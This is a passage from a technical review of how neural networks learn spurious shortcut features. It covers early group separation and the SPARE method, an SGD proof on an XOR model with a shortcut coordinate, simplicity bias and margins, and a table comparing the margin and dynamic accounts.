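per unit of time. A stronger spurious feature therefore slows the learning of the core feature from the very first steps. This result applies only near the start of training, and their theorem about negative minority margins is also limited to an unspecified initial period.

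### Early separation of the groups

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved that the groups separate early in a two-layer network trained with a squared loss. At first, the network behaves almost like a linear model. Let n_c be the number of examples in a class. Let n_maj be the number of those with the class's usual spurious feature, and n_other the number of examples in the other class that have it too. The contributions to the output then grow in proportion to

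core: ‖v_c‖²·n_c

spurious: ‖v_s‖²·(n_maj − n_other),

where ‖v_c‖ and ‖v_s‖ are the magnitudes of the two features. For the landbirds in Waterbirds, the counts are 3,682 and 3,442. For the waterbirds, they are 1,113 and 873. If the two features had the same magnitude, the core feature would thus contribute slightly more in both classes. The background gets ahead only if it is the stronger signal, by about 7% in squared magnitude for landbirds and 27% for waterbirds.

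A second theorem covers the nearly linear model after it has converged. It bounds the core feature's contribution using each feature's noise relative to its magnitude. If this ratio is R_s for the spurious feature and R_c for the core feature, the core contribution on a majority example is at most about √2·R_s/R_c, on a scale where the label is 1. If the spurious feature has a tenth of the core feature's relative noise, the core contribution is at most about 0.14. The theorem requires balanced classes and a minority whose share goes to zero as the dataset grows.

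Yang and colleagues turned this into a method called SPARE. It trains a network for an epoch or two, clusters the examples in each class by the network's outputs, and then trains with small clusters sampled more often. Training does not use group labels, but in the benchmark experiments Yang and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose when to cluster. Their 2024 experiments included CMNIST, a set of coloured digits, and UrbanCars, which has two spurious features, the background and a nearby object. The experiments gave the following worst-group accuracies, in per cent.

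| Dataset | ERM | SPARE | Epoch of clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 91.6 | 2 |
| CelebA | 47.7 | 90.3 | 1 |
| CMNIST | 0.0 | 83.0 | 2 |
| UrbanCars | 28.4 | 76.9 | 2 |

These results are good evidence that the network's outputs reveal the groups almost at once. Except on CMNIST, the image networks were pretrained, so they already had features for backgrounds and faces. The groups took longer to separate in a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on part of ImageNet. By epoch 8, clustering showed that the network associated green leaves with insects, and it still relied on the leaves at the end of training.

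Fazla and Hashemi observed the difference in learning speed more directly. While a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, they measured its average output on whole images of landbirds on land, on the birds alone and on the backgrounds alone. The output converged much faster for the backgrounds than for the birds.

### A shortcut learned without memorisation

In all these experiments, networks saw the same training images repeatedly, so they could memorise the minority. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a network can learn a shortcut even when every batch contains new examples.

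Each input has d coordinates, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they are equal, which is the exclusive or (XOR) rule. Neither coordinate predicts the label by itself, so the network has to learn how they combine. The third coordinate is the shortcut and disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of examples. The remaining coordinates are random. SGD trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network on the logistic loss.

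The proof follows the network through these stages:

1. In a very short initial phase, the sign of each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut comes to match the sign of its output weight.
2. The shortcut's weight then grows exponentially. Majority examples have a margin of about γ and minority examples a margin of about −γ.
3. As γ increases, majority examples pull less and the shortcut grows more slowly. The growth of the XOR feature is also suppressed, by a factor of about e^(−γ).

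At the end of training, majority accuracy is close to 100% and minority accuracy is close to zero. Margalit Glasgow showed in 2024 that the same kind of network learns XOR from about the same number of examples when there is no shortcut.

The theorem requires the minority fraction λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. If λ is fixed, the shortcut stops growing when γ reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), and the XOR feature can catch up. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, several units began to learn XOR around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, although other units kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that last-layer retraining works by giving more weight to the units that learned XOR.

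For a single idealised unit, they calculate how long the XOR feature takes to overtake the shortcut:

time ≈ ln(√γ/w₀)/(2λ(1 − λ)γ), with γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ),

where w₀ is the XOR feature's initial weight. With w₀ = 0.01, this takes about 18 units of time if the minority share is 5%, 59 if it is 1% and 404 if it is 0.1%. A network trained for a fixed time could therefore learn the core feature in one dataset and miss it in another that has fewer minority examples, even though the core feature is equally reliable in both.

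### Simple features and small margins

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) reported results that seem to contradict margin maximisation directly. They trained networks on data in which a simple feature and more complex ones each predicted the label. The networks relied on the simple feature alone, although a boundary that also used the others would have been farther from the examples. For instance, if two perpendicular features both take the values ±1, a boundary based on one is at distance 1 from every example, while a boundary based on both can be at distance √2.

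This need not contradict Lyu and Li's theorem, which concerns the normalised margin. Shah and colleagues considered the distance from inputs to the decision boundary, which is the same as the normalised margin only for a linear classifier. In a deep network, a complex feature may require large weights, so a network with a larger normalised margin can have a boundary closer to its inputs. The result does show that gradient descent on a deep network doesn't reliably produce a large margin in input space, which is the kind people often mean when they link margins to robustness.

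Yang and colleagues present their second theorem as an explanation of this behaviour. The network fits most examples with the feature that has less relative noise, which leaves little loss to reduce by learning another. Similarly, the Dominoes network of Kirichenko and colleagues used only the handwritten digit when both halves of the image always agreed. Such data contain no minority examples to memorise, so the network's reliance on the digit must come from how fast it learns each feature or how large the weights for each have to be.

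### What the two accounts predict

The margin account explains a network's errors by the solution that training approaches, and the dynamic account by the order in which training learns the features. Their predictions differ for some of the observations above:

| Observation | Margin account | Dynamic account |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the groups weakens the shortcut | Predicted | Predicted |
| A shortcut with a larger scale has more influence | Predicted if memorising takes little extra norm | Predicted |
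| Outputs separate the groups within two epochs | No prediction | Predicted |
| The shortcut dominates even when every example is new | Not explained by memorisation | Proved for XOR with a very small minority |
| The network fits minority training images but misclassifies new ones | Predicted | Requires memorisation as well |
| Large networks lose the benefit of reweighting | Predicted | Not explained by the order of learning alone |

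Both accounts predict that balanced groups help, so the main result of Hill and colleagues cannot be used to distinguish them. In the equations for c and s, the spurious contribution starts at zero and stays there when p = 1/2.

The ERM experiments on Waterbirds from 2019 suggest that both the order of learning and memorisation contribute to the errors. Worst-group test accuracy was 6.7% when training stopped early and 60.0% after full training. This fits the dynamic account, which predicts that the network first misclassifies nearly all minority examples and then partly recovers. Memorisation explains the remaining gap between training and test accuracy on that group, which the order of learning doesn't explain. Yang and colleagues combine the two mechanisms in a similar way, with the network learning the shortcut first and the more complex functions it learns later overfitting the small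 groups.

Duplicating majority images would help to distinguish the margin account from the dynamic account. Copies add no new constraints, so the max-margin classifier stays the same, but they increase p and so give the shortcut a larger head start. Weighting the loss has the same effect as adding copies, so Byrd and Lipton's experiments are a rough version of this test. The effect of their weights faded over long training. The evidence is indirect because they weighted classes, not groups, but it suggests that the dynamic account applies better to training runs of ordinary length, and the margin account to very long ones.
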